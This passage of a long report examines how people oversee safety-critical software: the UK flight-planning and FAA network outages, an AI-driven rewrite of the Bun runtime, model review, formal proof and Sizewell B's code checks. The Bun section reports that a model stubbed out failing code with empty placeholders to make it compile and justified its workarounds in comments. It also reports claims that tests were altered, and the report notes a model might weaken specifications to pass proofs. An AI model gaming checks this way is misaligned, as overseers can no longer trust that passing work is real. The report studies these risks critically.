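| 11:53 | NERL contacts the design expert, and full hardware restarts begin |
| 12:32 | The stored flight data runs out |
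| 12:39 | NERL holds its first call with Frequentis Comsoft |
| 12:58 | Frequentis Comsoft tells NERL how to isolate the faulty message |
| 13:26 | Test flight plans go through |
| 18:03 | The last flight restrictions have ended |

None of the restarts could have worked, because the message system that feeds FPRSA-R keeps each message at the front of its queue until FPRSA-R acknowledges it. FPRSA-R always shut down before acknowledging the Los Angeles plan, so after every restart it received the same plan and shut down again. NERL's engineers knew each system well but knew less about how the two worked together. The supplier's engineers understood that interaction and found the answer within about half an hour. To fix the problem, NERL had to move one message to another queue.

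The first successful test came 4 hours 54 minutes after the failure, and 4 hours 7 minutes of that passed before the supplier joined in. Much of that delay came from staffing and procedure. The specialist took an hour and a half to reach the site, NERL's rules required engineers to work through the support levels in order, and no single person was in charge of the incident. Lack of knowledge also contributed. The design expert did not recognise the fault message, and NERL had no clear documents showing how its systems connected. NERL's own investigation called it "effectively impossible" to keep an up-to-date map of them and rated this a minor finding, but the panel considered it major.

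Frequentis Comsoft, NERL's supplier, told the panel that it would have been unreasonable to expect NERL's engineers to find the cause alone. This means that NERL was running a system it could not repair without the company's help.

Staff entering data by hand could process about 60 flight plans an hour, while the automatic system could process around 800. NERL therefore cut the flights it would accept from 360 an hour at 11:00 to 30 an hour at 13:00. The outage affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. NERL's penalty was about £1.8 million. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result, and the panel praised NERL's staff for that.

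The CAA had barely looked at FPRSA-R since its introduction. It had three engineering inspectors overseeing NERL before 2018 and two afterwards. In 2023 it audited 38 of the 101 changes that NERL reported, but chose to audit none of the upgrades to FPRSA-R. It reasoned that the changes were small and that a failure would not endanger aircraft, much as the FAA argues about SMART. The CAA was right about the danger, but a regulator that selects systems for audit by safety alone will tend to skip those whose failure can strand hundreds of thousands of people without endangering them.

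The panel made 34 recommendations, many of them about passengers' rights. It asked NERL to review how it checks suppliers' software, which of its backups run different software, and whether enough skilled engineers are on site when traffic is heavy. NERL estimated that having specialists on site at all times would take 102 more staff and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year, so the panel suggested covering at least the summer. The panel also asked the CAA to review its resources for overseeing NERL and to give more weight to lost capacity when choosing what to audit. It asked the whole industry to rehearse major failures regularly.

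NERL had already installed filters to block a repeat of the same fault. Its replacement for FPRSA-R, originally due in 2015, is now due in 2030, by which time the staff who understand the old system will have retired. The inquiry was also slow, and the Civil Aviation Authority lists the final report under 14 November 2024, more than 14 months after the outage.

### A router in Arkansas

The FAA's telecommunications network connects radars and radio sites to the centres where controllers work. L3Harris, a defence and technology company, runs the network under a contract that a predecessor won in 2002. The company is replacing old copper lines with optical fibre, which requires new routers, the devices that direct data around a network. The new routers, made by Juniper, have to work alongside older ones made by Cisco.

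Bedford described what went wrong to a House subcommittee on 1 December, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. On 21 October an L3Harris technician tried to install a Juniper router at El Dorado, Arkansas, but failed, and the work stopped. He returned on 13 November and again had difficulty. He did not know that a fault in the main fibre line was preventing the router from configuring itself properly. Eventually he forced the installation through, and the router sent a flood of messages over a backup copper line into the rest of the network.

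The flood amounted to about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to FAA figures reported in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). By about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, it had made communications unstable at 17 of the 22 en route centres. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* reported that radar and radio signals came and went on both the controllers' main and backup lines. The flood could reach the backup lines too, so they helped no more than the British backup had.

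Ryan (2026), in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, reported that the halt began at about 3:54 p.m., when more than 3,500 aircraft were in the air. The network stabilized after L3Harris disconnected El Dorado and a second site, in Amarillo, Texas, where another new router had malfunctioned. Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m.

L3Harris was supposed to monitor the network, but an FAA employee helped pinpoint El Dorado hours after the trouble began, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. Cisco wrote in its analysis that L3Harris's delay in detecting the instability had prolonged the outage. L3Harris says its operations centre is fully staffed around the clock.

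### How the explanations changed

On the night of the outage, officials blamed overloaded switches and routers in the FAA's ageing network. Duffy said recently installed digital equipment had kept working while older systems had problems. By the next day, he was saying that L3Harris's fibre work might have set off a router failure (McGreevy, 2026, *Who is L3Harris*). The FAA later traced the flood to the new Juniper routers, so the first account had nearly reversed the roles of old and new equipment.

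On 30 November, L3Harris blamed an "incompatibility" between two types of router, made worse by the recent change from copper to fibre, and said it had asked the router manufacturer for a software change. The next day, Bedford told Congress that a preliminary analysis had identified the cause as a wrong configuration and a bad installation. On 2 December, Duffy told a Senate subcommittee that the router was sound and that L3Harris had set it up and placed it wrongly.

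Cisco's analysis, which the Journal reported the day after the Senate hearing, supports Duffy on this point. Cisco concluded that the two makes of router can work together, but that L3Harris had switched on a broadcasting feature in the wrong places. Routers with that feature belong at the centre of a network, and El Dorado is at the edge. Cisco has an interest in this conclusion, since the flood overwhelmed its own routers. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns Juniper, also says its device worked as the installer had configured it. It says nobody has asked it to change its software, while the Journal's sources say L3Harris asked Cisco to change Cisco's.

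These accounts mostly fit together. A technician forced through an installation on a faulty line, the new router had an unsuitable setting, and the older routers could not handle the result. Each party has emphasised the part that suits it. Calling the problem an "incompatibility" divides the blame between L3Harris and its suppliers, while calling it a "bad installation" puts the blame on L3Harris. Old equipment is the best argument for more money, and the administration, which was asking for $30 billion to modernise air traffic control shortly before the outage, raised its request to $50 billion within days. When a congressman asked why, Bedford said the question was above his pay grade, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*.

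These explanations don't establish why nobody caught the fault before it spread. L3Harris had put at least 68 routers of this type into service without trouble, and officials describe the technician as experienced. But by the 3/p rule, 68 successes exclude only failure rates above about 4.4%. At that rate, nearly 160 of the more than 3,600 router conversions L3Harris expects to make would go wrong. The failed attempt on 21 October was also a warning, and the FAA and L3Harris had 23 days to act on it.

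### Who was supervising the contractor

At the Senate hearing, Duffy complained that L3Harris had not handed over its network logs from the day of the outage. "I can't get the logs because they own it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that L3Harris told the Associated Press it had given the FAA full access and that agency officials had been reading the logs at its headquarters since 14 November. Both statements could be true if officials could read the logs there but not take copies.

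Senator Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, asked whether the contract required L3Harris to provide the logs. Duffy replied that he had not seen the exact language, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What caused the Nov. 13 FAA nationwide ground stop?*. His answer is surprising nearly three weeks after the outage, especially since L3Harris billed the FAA $950 million in fiscal 2026. Bedford told reporters that the FAA had also been unable to interview the technician.

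Duffy conceded that there should have been "far better oversight". The FAA also helps test new equipment, so it cannot blame poor testing entirely on its contractor. It also had an earlier warning. Hanson recounts that a router misconfigured by a technician from L3Harris's predecessor delayed 820 flights in 2009. According to the Journal, the FAA's report on that outage found that a system for alerting engineers to overloaded routers had failed.

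Since the November outage, the FAA has switched off the suspect function on about 60 other Juniper routers and stopped installing new ones. Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and to audit the FAA's supervision of it. He also wants an outside company to help monitor the network, and named AT&T, Lumen and Verizon as candidates. Such a company could notice trouble sooner, but the FAA would then be relying on one contractor to tell it about another. CBS News' *Problems at FAA run far deeper* quotes Duffy as saying the FAA will also bring in its own monitoring tools. These will be useful only if the FAA has staff who can interpret them, and CBS News travel editor Peter Greenberg argued that the agency has too few inspectors even for its existing work.

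### Old systems and slow replacement

Some evidence supports the officials who blamed old equipment. In January 2023 the FAA grounded departures for about two hours after a system that warns pilots of hazards failed. The system was more than 30 years old, and the FAA later determined that contract workers had deleted critical files. The FAA then assessed all 138 of its air traffic control systems and rated 51 unsustainable and another 54 potentially unsustainable, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (2024).

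GAO found 17 critical systems especially worrying. The FAA did not plan to finish replacing 13 of them for at least six years, and had no replacement project for the other four, one of which was only two years old. Krause (2025), in *Air Traffic Control*, told Congress that 74 of the 105 doubtful systems had at least one problem typical of ageing technology, such as scarce spare parts or a shortage of technicians who could repair them.

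Planning was also slow, with eleven modernisation projects taking an average of four years and seven months to set a baseline for cost, schedule and performance. They received little oversight until they had one. The FAA council responsible for supervising investments did not consistently monitor the biggest risks, and it let three projects move ahead without reviewing all the required documents.

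GAO now counts five of its seven recommendations as carried out. For example, the council now gets quarterly reports on projects without baselines and reviews all the high risks. GAO closed another recommendation after the FAA stopped requiring three senior officials to approve each business case every year and had an internal branch review the cases instead. The two recommendations still open call for the FAA to set baselines faster and to report to Congress on how it is managing the risks of every critical, unsustainable system. The FAA's modernisation plan of May 2025 partly addressed the recommendation on reporting to Congress.

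Congress provided $12.5 billion for the work in 2025, and by December 2026 the FAA had committed about $4.5 billion of it. Bedford said the agency was late in building the replacement for the L3Harris network and the common automation platform. Newer equipment should handle a flood of messages better. But the installation that started this flood was part of the modernisation, and replacing equipment faster will give the FAA more installations to supervise.

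### What slow diagnosis suggests about AI-built systems

Both operators had the authority to limit traffic and used it well enough to keep people safe. The FAA halted departures within about half an hour of the instability spreading. Both operators took much longer to understand what had gone wrong, because their suppliers held the knowledge they needed and, in the American case, the logs.

AI-written code could make this worse. The British repair depended on a few engineers at Frequentis Comsoft who understood how two systems fitted together. If a language model had written that software and nobody had studied it closely, the supplier might have had no such engineers, and the work could have taken a day instead of half an hour. A learned component would be even harder to repair. Engineers could replay the flight plan and reproduce the failure, but they would find no missing piece of logic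 to restore.

The outages do not prove that any of this would happen. Most of the British delay came before anyone at the supplier had looked at the problem, and the time an engineer needs to travel to work does not depend on who wrote the code. A language model with access to the logs of both British systems might even have shortened the outage by detecting within minutes that the same message came back after every restart, though nobody appears to have tried this. The two cases are also a biased sample, because they became famous for their slow diagnosis, while faults that engineers fix in ten minutes rarely lead to a public inquiry.

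The rehearsals the British panel recommended could provide better evidence. An operator could plant similar faults in test copies of two systems, one written by people and one by a language model, and measure how long its own engineers take to find them without calling the supplier.

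## Half a million lines of code rewritten by AI in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had copies of an AI model translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code into another language in eleven days. Bun is not safety-critical, and when it crashes, somebody usually has to restart a server. But its developers have published a lot about the checks they used instead of reading the new code, and users have since found some problems those checks missed.

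*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is the fullest account of the rewrite. Sumner discloses that the AI company Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he works there, and that he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. His account is therefore a vendor-reported evaluation, one that a company publishes about its own product. Outsiders can check parts of it because Bun's code is public.

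### How the rewrite worked

Sumner wrote Bun in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. A program that fails to release memory slowly uses up the machine's supply. A program that releases it too early may read or overwrite the data now stored there, a fault called use-after-free. Bun kept having both problems. Rust, the new language, releases memory automatically. Its compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, also rejects most code that could use memory after releasing it.

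Sumner spent about three hours discussing with the model how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and the model wrote up the discussion as a guide. After a trial on three files, he had the model translate all 1,448. About 50 automated workflows ran over the eleven days, with up to 64 copies of the model working at once. In a typical workflow, one copy wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. At their fastest, the workflows produced about 1,300 lines a minute.

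None of the first draft worked. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the copies divided among themselves and fixed. They then ran Bun's existing tests and repaired whatever failed. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. On 14 May every test passed on all six platforms, and Sumner merged the new code into the main version. The model's work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

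Sumner spent most of his time watching the workflows and changing their instructions. When he asked for code that would compile, the model replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. It also began adding long comments to justify its workarounds. He told the copies of the model that reviewed the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and a few hours later the problem had stopped.

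### How long it would take to read

Sumner says he read a lot of the new code next to the old, but he doesn't claim to have read all of it. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed records from courses in which engineers reviewed their own programs. They found that 200 lines an hour or less was an effective rate for a single reviewer. Reviewers who kept to it found more than half of the defects.

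At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,700 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work, to read the 535,496 lines of old code. The new code is longer. Sumner puts it at about 780,000 lines in July, which would take 3,900 hours. A line count in *AI and Rust triggers*, a thread on a FreeBSD forum, gives 732,281 lines of Rust at the merge, excluding comments and blank lines, which would take about 3,700 hours. Bun would have needed between 30 and 44 reviewers, each working eight hours a day, to finish within the eleven days.

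Sumner estimates that three engineers would have taken about a year to do the rewrite by hand. At 1,800 working hours a year each, that is 5,400 hours, so reading the AI's version properly would take between half and three-quarters as long as writing it by hand. Most of the labour saving came from nobody reading all the code, and a regulator who insisted on a full reading would remove most of that saving. The nuclear industry has nevertheless paid for line-by-line checking of reactor software at Sizewell B.

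The amount of code to read has kept growing since the merge. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a disappointed user, counted 15,800 changes from Bun's main automated account in one summer month, or about 22 an hour around the clock, against 790 from Sumner. Piirainen also quotes Sumner as saying that most proposed changes now "come from Claude prompting Claude". One programmer who objects to AI-written code started a rival version of Bun from the last Zig code. According to OpenNET's *Представлены Buz и Cruller, форки JavaScript-платформы Bun, продолжающие развитие на языке Zig*, even he plans to use AI tools to clean it up, because he considers it unrealistic to sort through about 600,000 lines by hand.

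Bun had one unusually determined engineer and a model that was not yet on sale. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers in a more ordinary setting. They submitted 2.09 times their baseline number of merge requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague reviews before they join the shared code. Reviewers accepted about the same share of requests as before, and developers later reversed about the same share of changes.

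The flat rates are mildly reassuring. If the code had become much worse and reviewers were still reading it as carefully as before, they should have rejected more of it. But the rates could also have stayed flat because the code got worse and the reviewers became less careful. If the same number of reviewers worked the same hours, each request would get less than half the attention it used to. A change is also reversed only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. The British flight-planning system ran for about five years with its fault in place, and the fault would not have shown up in a reversal rate during that time. Even if the share of bad changes stayed flat, 2.09 times as many changes would include about twice as many bad ones.

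### Tests

Bun's developers had written their tests in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so the same tests could run on the old and new versions. On Linux, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million individual checks, more than few projects have. The developers could also settle any doubt about the correct behavior by checking the old program, whereas new air traffic control software would have no older version to check against.

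Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted a test. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics complained some tests had been changed to make the Rust version pass. Both can be true, and some changes may have been legitimate. For example, one test required Bun to refuse a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, and it failed because the Rust version used less memory per level and could read the file. An outsider would need a list of the changed tests, with a reason for each, to judge whether any change hid a fault.

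By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, and he says his team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In Zig, a check could also perform a necessary step, such as adding a file to a list. The Rust translation used a kind of check that the compiler keeps in developers' own builds but removes from the version users receive. The necessary step was removed with it, so the fault didn't appear when developers ran their own builds.

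A second fault came from a placeholder. The Zig program could track 8.4 million file names. In the translation, the model temporarily set one number to 64, with a comment that a later stage would supply the real value. No later stage did, so the limit fell to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded it. A reader who noticed the comment could have caught this easily, but a test would have needed several hundred thousand file names to reveal the fault.

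Sumner's team also uses fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of odd inputs and checks for crashes. Fuzzing ran Bun's file-reading code 100 billion times and led to around 15 proposed repairs. It finds crashes that no person would think to test for, but it usually cannot detect a wrong answer that looks normal.

It is hard to say how many faults the rewrite introduced. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began using the Rust version on 17 June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun in his copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that Anthropic had shipped it. The first stable release followed on 20 August. *Bun v1.4.1* (Jarred, 2026) announced fixes for 202 issues two weeks later, and *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced fixes for 166 more in October. Those totals mix old faults, new features and possibly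 damage from the rewrite, so they don't give a fault rate for the AI's work.

By Sumner's count, the rewrite also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig version. In one test, the old version used 6.7 gigabytes of memory after repeating a task 2,000 times, and the new one used 0.6. Replacing 128 known bugs with 19 is a good result for a JavaScript runtime. The same numbers would not show that a flight control system had become safer, because one new fault could do more harm than all the old ones.

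### Static analysis

Static analysis tools examine code without running it. They can check every line within minutes, so they are the only substitute for human reading that easily keeps up with the amount of code a language model writes. The Rust compiler does some static analysis, and it ruled out many memory faults throughout Bun.

Rust lets a programmer mark a block of code as "unsafe", which switches off some of the compiler's checks and leaves the programmer responsible for that block. Sumner says about 4% of Bun's Rust code was inside such blocks in July, much of it to communicate with libraries written in other languages. A mistake in an unsafe block can affect code that isn't marked unsafe.

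This happened with a component called PathString. According to Random Chaos, a programmer could give it a block of memory, release the memory, and then read the contents through PathString, all without writing "unsafe" anywhere. This was a use-after-free fault, which Rust was meant to prevent. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) shows that the report was circulating on the forum Hacker News by 16 May, two days after the merge. Outsiders could find the fault so quickly because they had full access to the code, which the makers of most safety-critical software do not allow.

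The report relied on Miri, a tool that runs Rust code and checks for this kind of fault. According to Rust's documentation, Miri can report only on the runs it observes and cannot prove that code is free of such faults. Bun's developers have since added Miri to their routine checks. Three weeks after the merge, they were still fixing use-after-free faults and similar problems, according to *GC fixes, resolver hardening, and CI guardrails* (2026), a digest of changes to Bun.

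Safety-critical developers also use static analysis to enforce coding rules. One widely used set, MISRA C++, bans constructions in the C++ language that are ambiguous or easy to get wrong. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, asked five free chatbots for programs to compute checksums, short numbers used to detect whether data has changed in transit. The prompt required full compliance with MISRA C++, but none of the programs, which were 52 to 69 lines long, complied.

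DeepSeek's program had the fewest rule violations, 13, but didn't compile. ChatGPT's had 18, Copilot's 25, Gemini's 32 and Meta AI's 67. The counts make the code look worse than it was. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations were on one line of sample data, and only one violation of a mandatory rule was in the checksum code itself. ChatGPT corrected that one when Umer pointed it out.

The study used one prompt per chatbot and models that are now well over a year old, so it provides little evidence about which model is best. It does show that the tool worked as intended, since it found every one of these violations without anyone reading the code. But static analysis finds known kinds of bad code and can't determine whether a program does what its users need. For example, a checksum program with one wrong constant could follow all 226 MISRA rules and still let corrupted data through.

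### Review by another model

The obvious way to review code as fast as a model writes it is to have another model review it. Sumner gave the reviewing copies of the model only the proposed change, without the explanations from the copy that wrote it, and told them to assume the change was wrong.

This caught real faults. In one case, the new code called a library to close a connection, then immediately released the memory that described the connection. Because the library closes the connection slightly later, it would have used the released memory and then released it again. The compiler accepted the code, but a reviewing copy explained the fault and proposed a one-line repair. An experienced human reviewer could easily have missed the fault, because spotting it requires knowing about the library's delay.

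Two reviewing copies checked each translated file, so the faults that remained in the merged version presumably got past both. Sumner shows three of the "many" bugs the reviewers caught but doesn't say how many they missed, so nobody can judge how good the review was.

Engineers sometimes estimate the number of missed faults from the overlap between two reviewers. Suppose each reviewer finds 54 faults, 49 of them in common. The second reviewer has found 49 of the first reviewer's 54, or about 91%. If the second reviewer found the same share of all the faults, the total is about 60. Between them the reviewers have found 59, so only one should be left.

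The calculation assumes that the reviewers miss different faults. Suppose the code contains 100 faults, and neither reviewer can see 40 of them. Each finds 90% of the other 60, which gives 54 each and about 49 in common, the same figures as above. The estimate is still one missed fault, but the true number is 41, because the reviewers' agreement reflects only the faults they can see.

Human programmers have shared blind spots too. In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, 1,255 of the million inputs made at least two of the 27 programs fail. Language models have more in common than those programmers did, because developers train them on much of the same text, often by similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60%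 of the time. On a four-option question, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had built them.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found the same trend, and also found that a model grading other models' answers gives higher marks to models that resemble it. Using another company's model as the reviewer should therefore help, but probably less each year.

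These experiments mostly used exam-style questions, and finding faults in code is a different task. A model can make a mistake when writing code and still recognise it when told to look for mistakes, as Bun's reviewers did. Most of the 19 known faults were in code that looked right in both languages, which fits the idea of a shared blind spot, but human reviewers might have missed them for the same reason.

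A developer could measure this by planting a few hundred known faults in a copy of the code, some taken from accidents and past outages, and counting how many each reviewer finds. The developer would include human reviewers for comparison and check whether two models together find many more faults than one does. Until a developer has done this, a regulator has little reason to count a model's approval as an independent check under DO-178C.

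### Formal verification

A proof covers every possible input, including those nobody thought to test. The usual obstacle is the amount of work required. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) reports that it took about 20 person-years to prove that the core of an operating system, 8,700 lines of C, met its specification. At the same rate, proving Bun's 780,000 lines would take about 1,800 person-years.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have tried to produce the proofs automatically. In their system, FORGE, a language model writes a Java program from a list of requirements. Other software converts the Java into mathematical descriptions, and three established tools check them. Dafny checks whether each function meets its specification. FDR4 checks the order of events and whether the program can get stuck. FORGE uses Isabelle, which helps people construct and check mathematical proofs, to show that certain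 conditions hold in every state the program can reach. When a check fails, FORGE turns the failure into an instruction for the model, which tries again.

FORGE was tested on controllers for a ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that looks for gas leaks. It ran five times on each, and all 15 runs ended with a program that passed every check. When the model got only one try, none of 30 attempts produced a program that passed. When it could keep trying but received only the compiler's error messages, every run failed the checks. FORGE's success clearly depended on the feedback from the proof tools.

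The largest of these programs had 618 lines, so Bun is more than 1,200 times as long. The programs also had to be written in a restricted form of Java that FORGE can convert reliably. The proofs are about the converted description, so an error in the converter could produce a valid proof that doesn't hold for the original program.

Large programs are harder to prove correct because the proofs about separate functions have to fit together. Wei and colleagues cite the DafnyComp benchmark, on which models' success fell by 92% when a proof had to span several functions. On another benchmark, CLEVER, models solved about one of 161 problems that required both a program and its full proof. Both benchmarks date from 2025 and newer models probably do better, but a proof of a large program depends on reasoning across functions.

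Even a perfect proof is only as good as the specification. Take a simple collision alarm that should sound if two aircraft will come within five nautical miles of each other in the next ten minutes. An engineer writes this down as a formal specification:

*The alarm sounds if, at any whole minute from 0 to 10, the predicted distance is less than 5 nautical miles.*

A model writes a program that predicts both aircraft's positions at each whole minute, calculates the eleven distances between them, and sounds the alarm if any is below five. It is easy to prove that this program meets the specification for every pair of aircraft, at any speed and in any direction.

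If two airliners start 24 nautical miles apart at the same height and fly straight at each other at 480 knots each, the distance between them shrinks by 16 nautical miles every minute.

| Minute | Distance in nautical miles | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | no |
| 1 | 8 | no |
| 2 | 8, having already passed through each other | no |
| 3 | 24 | no |

The aircraft collide after 90 seconds and the alarm never sounds. They are within five miles of each other for only 37.5 seconds, which can fall between two whole minutes. If the starting distance varies at random, the alarm will miss 37.5% of head-on encounters at this speed. The proof contains no error, but the engineer wrote "at any whole minute" where the intended requirement was "at any moment".

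Tests derived from the same specification would not reveal the mistake either. A controller or pilot who read the one-sentence specification might well ask what happens between the minutes. The problem would be much harder to spot in several hundred lines of code.

The main practical benefit of proof for an overseer is that people can read the specification instead of the program. But the specification can still be long. FORGE's three controllers had 23, 51 and 81 requirements, or one for every eight to twelve lines of code. If that ratio held for a program of half a million lines, somebody would have to read and understand more than 40,000 requirements and check that none was missing.

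### Whether AI could make software safer than it is now

There is a serious case that it could. A proof checker applies the same test whoever wrote the proof. If a model makes 99 bad attempts and one good one, the checker rejects the 99, and only computing time is lost. Review by a model lacks this protection because a wrong opinion looks much like a right one. If proofs became cheap enough, developers could use them for software that today is only tested, which would improve on current practice as well as help keep up with AI.

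Proofs would also suit a regulator with few specialists. An FAA engineer could run the proof checker on the agency's own computer instead of taking the manufacturer's word that a proof is valid. The engineer would still need to judge the specification and its assumptions about sensors, timing and hardware, but could spend nearly all the available time on that.

Bun's rewrite supports a more modest version of the same argument. Its developers had known for years how to avoid many of their memory faults, but hadn't done so because a rewrite would have taken a year. The rewrite became worth trying when AI could do it in eleven days. Safety-critical systems also have overdue improvements, and some, like the replacement for the British flight-planning system, are more than a decade late. But most of that delay may have little to do with writing code, in which case faster coding would not shorten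 it much.

The empty placeholders in Bun show how proofs could go wrong when AI makes them easy to produce. The model was told to make the code compile, and the easiest way was to remove the difficult parts. A model told to make a proof succeed has a similar shortcut if it can edit the specification, since a weaker claim is easier to prove. Developers can prevent this by blocking the model from changing the specification. In FORGE's trials, people had prepared the requirements beforehand.

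The fault in the British flight-planning system would make a good trial for this approach. The relevant property is simple to state: for every valid flight plan, the point where the aircraft leaves British airspace comes after the point where it enters. Anyone who tried to prove this about the original program would have failed, and could have found out why before the system went into service. The attempt would have exposed the fault only if the definition of a valid flight plan allowed two waypoints to share a name, as NERL's design document did.

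## Line-by-line checking of reactor software at Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast, started up in 1995. A program called the primary protection system monitors its reactor and shuts it down when a reading passes a safe limit. Before start-up, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), then Britain's nuclear safety regulator, made the operator, Nuclear Electric, show that independent engineers had examined the code. The effort took about 250 person-years, according to a figure quoted in 1992.

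### A small program with a backup

Four separate sets of computers, called guardlines, read the plant's instruments and vote on whether to shut down the reactor. If two of the four vote to shut down, the control rods drop into the core and stop the nuclear reaction. The design was simple even for its time. Wilson's *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station* describes a program that repeats one loop at a fixed pace on 8086 processors, a type of chip from the 1970s. The program is stored in read-only memory, so changing it requires fitting new chips.

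The main protection functions took about 100,000 lines of source code, excluding comments. That figure comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Verification and Validation of Software Related to Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation* (1999), as quoted in *Street cred has no place in guidelines for nuclear power stations* (2013), a post on the programmer's blog Shape of Code. Each guardline also used about 100,000 lines of configuration and calibration data. Engineers had to get those right too, because correct code with the wrong temperature limit would not protect anyone. But unlike the numbers in a learned component, a temperature limit has a meaning, so an engineer can check it against the design documents.

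Even a program this small could not be the reactor's only protection. According to Welbourne's *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*, many regulators want radioactive releases to happen less than once in a million years, but some faults, such as a loss of the water supply to the boilers, can happen up to ten times a year. The protection must therefore fail no more than once in 10 million demands. Welbourne, whose former company helped Nuclear Electric with the safety case, writes that the best claim anyone can justify for a single system is between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000.

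The usual safeguard is a second system that works differently. If one system fails once in 10,000 demands and the other once in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10 million. A minister told the British Parliament that Sizewell B would have a secondary system without computers (Hansard, 1989). The French and Canadian reactors that Welbourne describes used a second computer system instead. The British choice was safer, since two programs can contain the same mistake. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), a report by a government advisory group, called claims of extreme reliability "not believable" if they assume that two programs fail completely independently.

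Welbourne doesn't give the failure rate Nuclear Electric claimed for the Sizewell program or the one the NII accepted. Under the 1991 guide for British assessors, the NII should not have accepted a rate below one failure in 10,000 demands.

### How the checking worked

The American company Westinghouse supplied the program, and Nuclear Electric organised the reviews and analysis. The NII had learned from Canada, where the regulator demanded much more evidence for the Darlington plant's software when developers had nearly finished it. Hansard (1992) also records several years of NII meetings with foreign regulators.

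According to Welbourne, engineers at Sizewell reviewed the documents and the code, traced requirements to the program, and analysed the code with software tools. The main tool was MALPAS, a static analysis program. It represents a program as a network of points and arrows, then works out the program's structure, its use of data and the links between its inputs and outputs, according to Wikipedia's *MALPAS Software Static Analysis Toolset*. It can also help prove that the code meets its specification.

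An invented example shows what each step adds. Suppose a guardline must vote to shut down if the temperature is above 320°C or if the temperature sensor has failed. A programmer writes:

```
if the sensor is working, set "reading" to the temperature
if "reading" is above 320, vote to shut down
otherwise, do not vote
```

| Step | Result for this program |
|---|---|
| Structure | Every line can run, and the program always reaches its end |
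| Use of data | If the sensor has failed, the program uses "reading" without setting it, so an old value remains |
| Inputs and outputs | The vote can depend on an earlier temperature, which the requirement does not mention |
| Proof against the specification | The proof fails, because with a failed sensor and an old reading of 300 the program does not vote |

A test could easily miss this fault. If a tester raised the temperature to 330°C, saw the vote and then disconnected the sensor, the vote would continue and the program would seem to work.

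MALPAS analysed the source code, but the processors run the compiled version, so Nuclear Electric also had to show that the contents of the memory chips matched the source. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System* (Ward 1993) cites a paper on this comparison by two Nuclear Electric engineers, so the operator's staff evidently had access to the source code. That was far better access than the FAA had to its contractor's network logs after the November 2026 outage. Welbourne does not mention whether the NII held its own copy of the code.

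Engineers also connected the system to a test rig, fed it randomly varying plant conditions and checked its response. Welbourne doesn't say how many tests were run for Sizewell, but reports a total of about 10,000 successful test shutdowns at Darlington. By the 3/p rule, these support a claim of about three failures in 10,000 demands, but he understood the claim for each Darlington system to be one failure in 10,000. The remaining confidence had to come from analysing the code and how developers produced it.

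### Was it worth 250 person-years?

Checking the 100,000 lines took 250 person-years, or 400 lines per person-year, which is close to the rate of the seL4 operating system proof. At 1,800 working hours a year, each line took four and a half hours. One person reading 200 lines an hour could have read the whole program in 500 hours, so reading was a tiny part of the job.

Welbourne does not report how many faults the checkers found or how many could have prevented a shutdown, and both figures would help in judging whether the work was worthwhile. In 1998 the advisory group recommended that the organisations involved record their experience in detail while people still remembered it.

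Welbourne gives two reasons to doubt that checking code line by line is the best use of so much effort. He mentions informal reports that, after handover, engineers find about as many defects in the requirements of very high integrity systems as in the code. As with the collision alarm, a proof would miss the defects in the requirements. He also describes an older British reactor whose control software was tested in turn by control engineers, programmers and a separate site team. A later analysis found that no programming error had required a change to that software since handover. But this was control software rather than the main protection system, and some faults may never have appeared.

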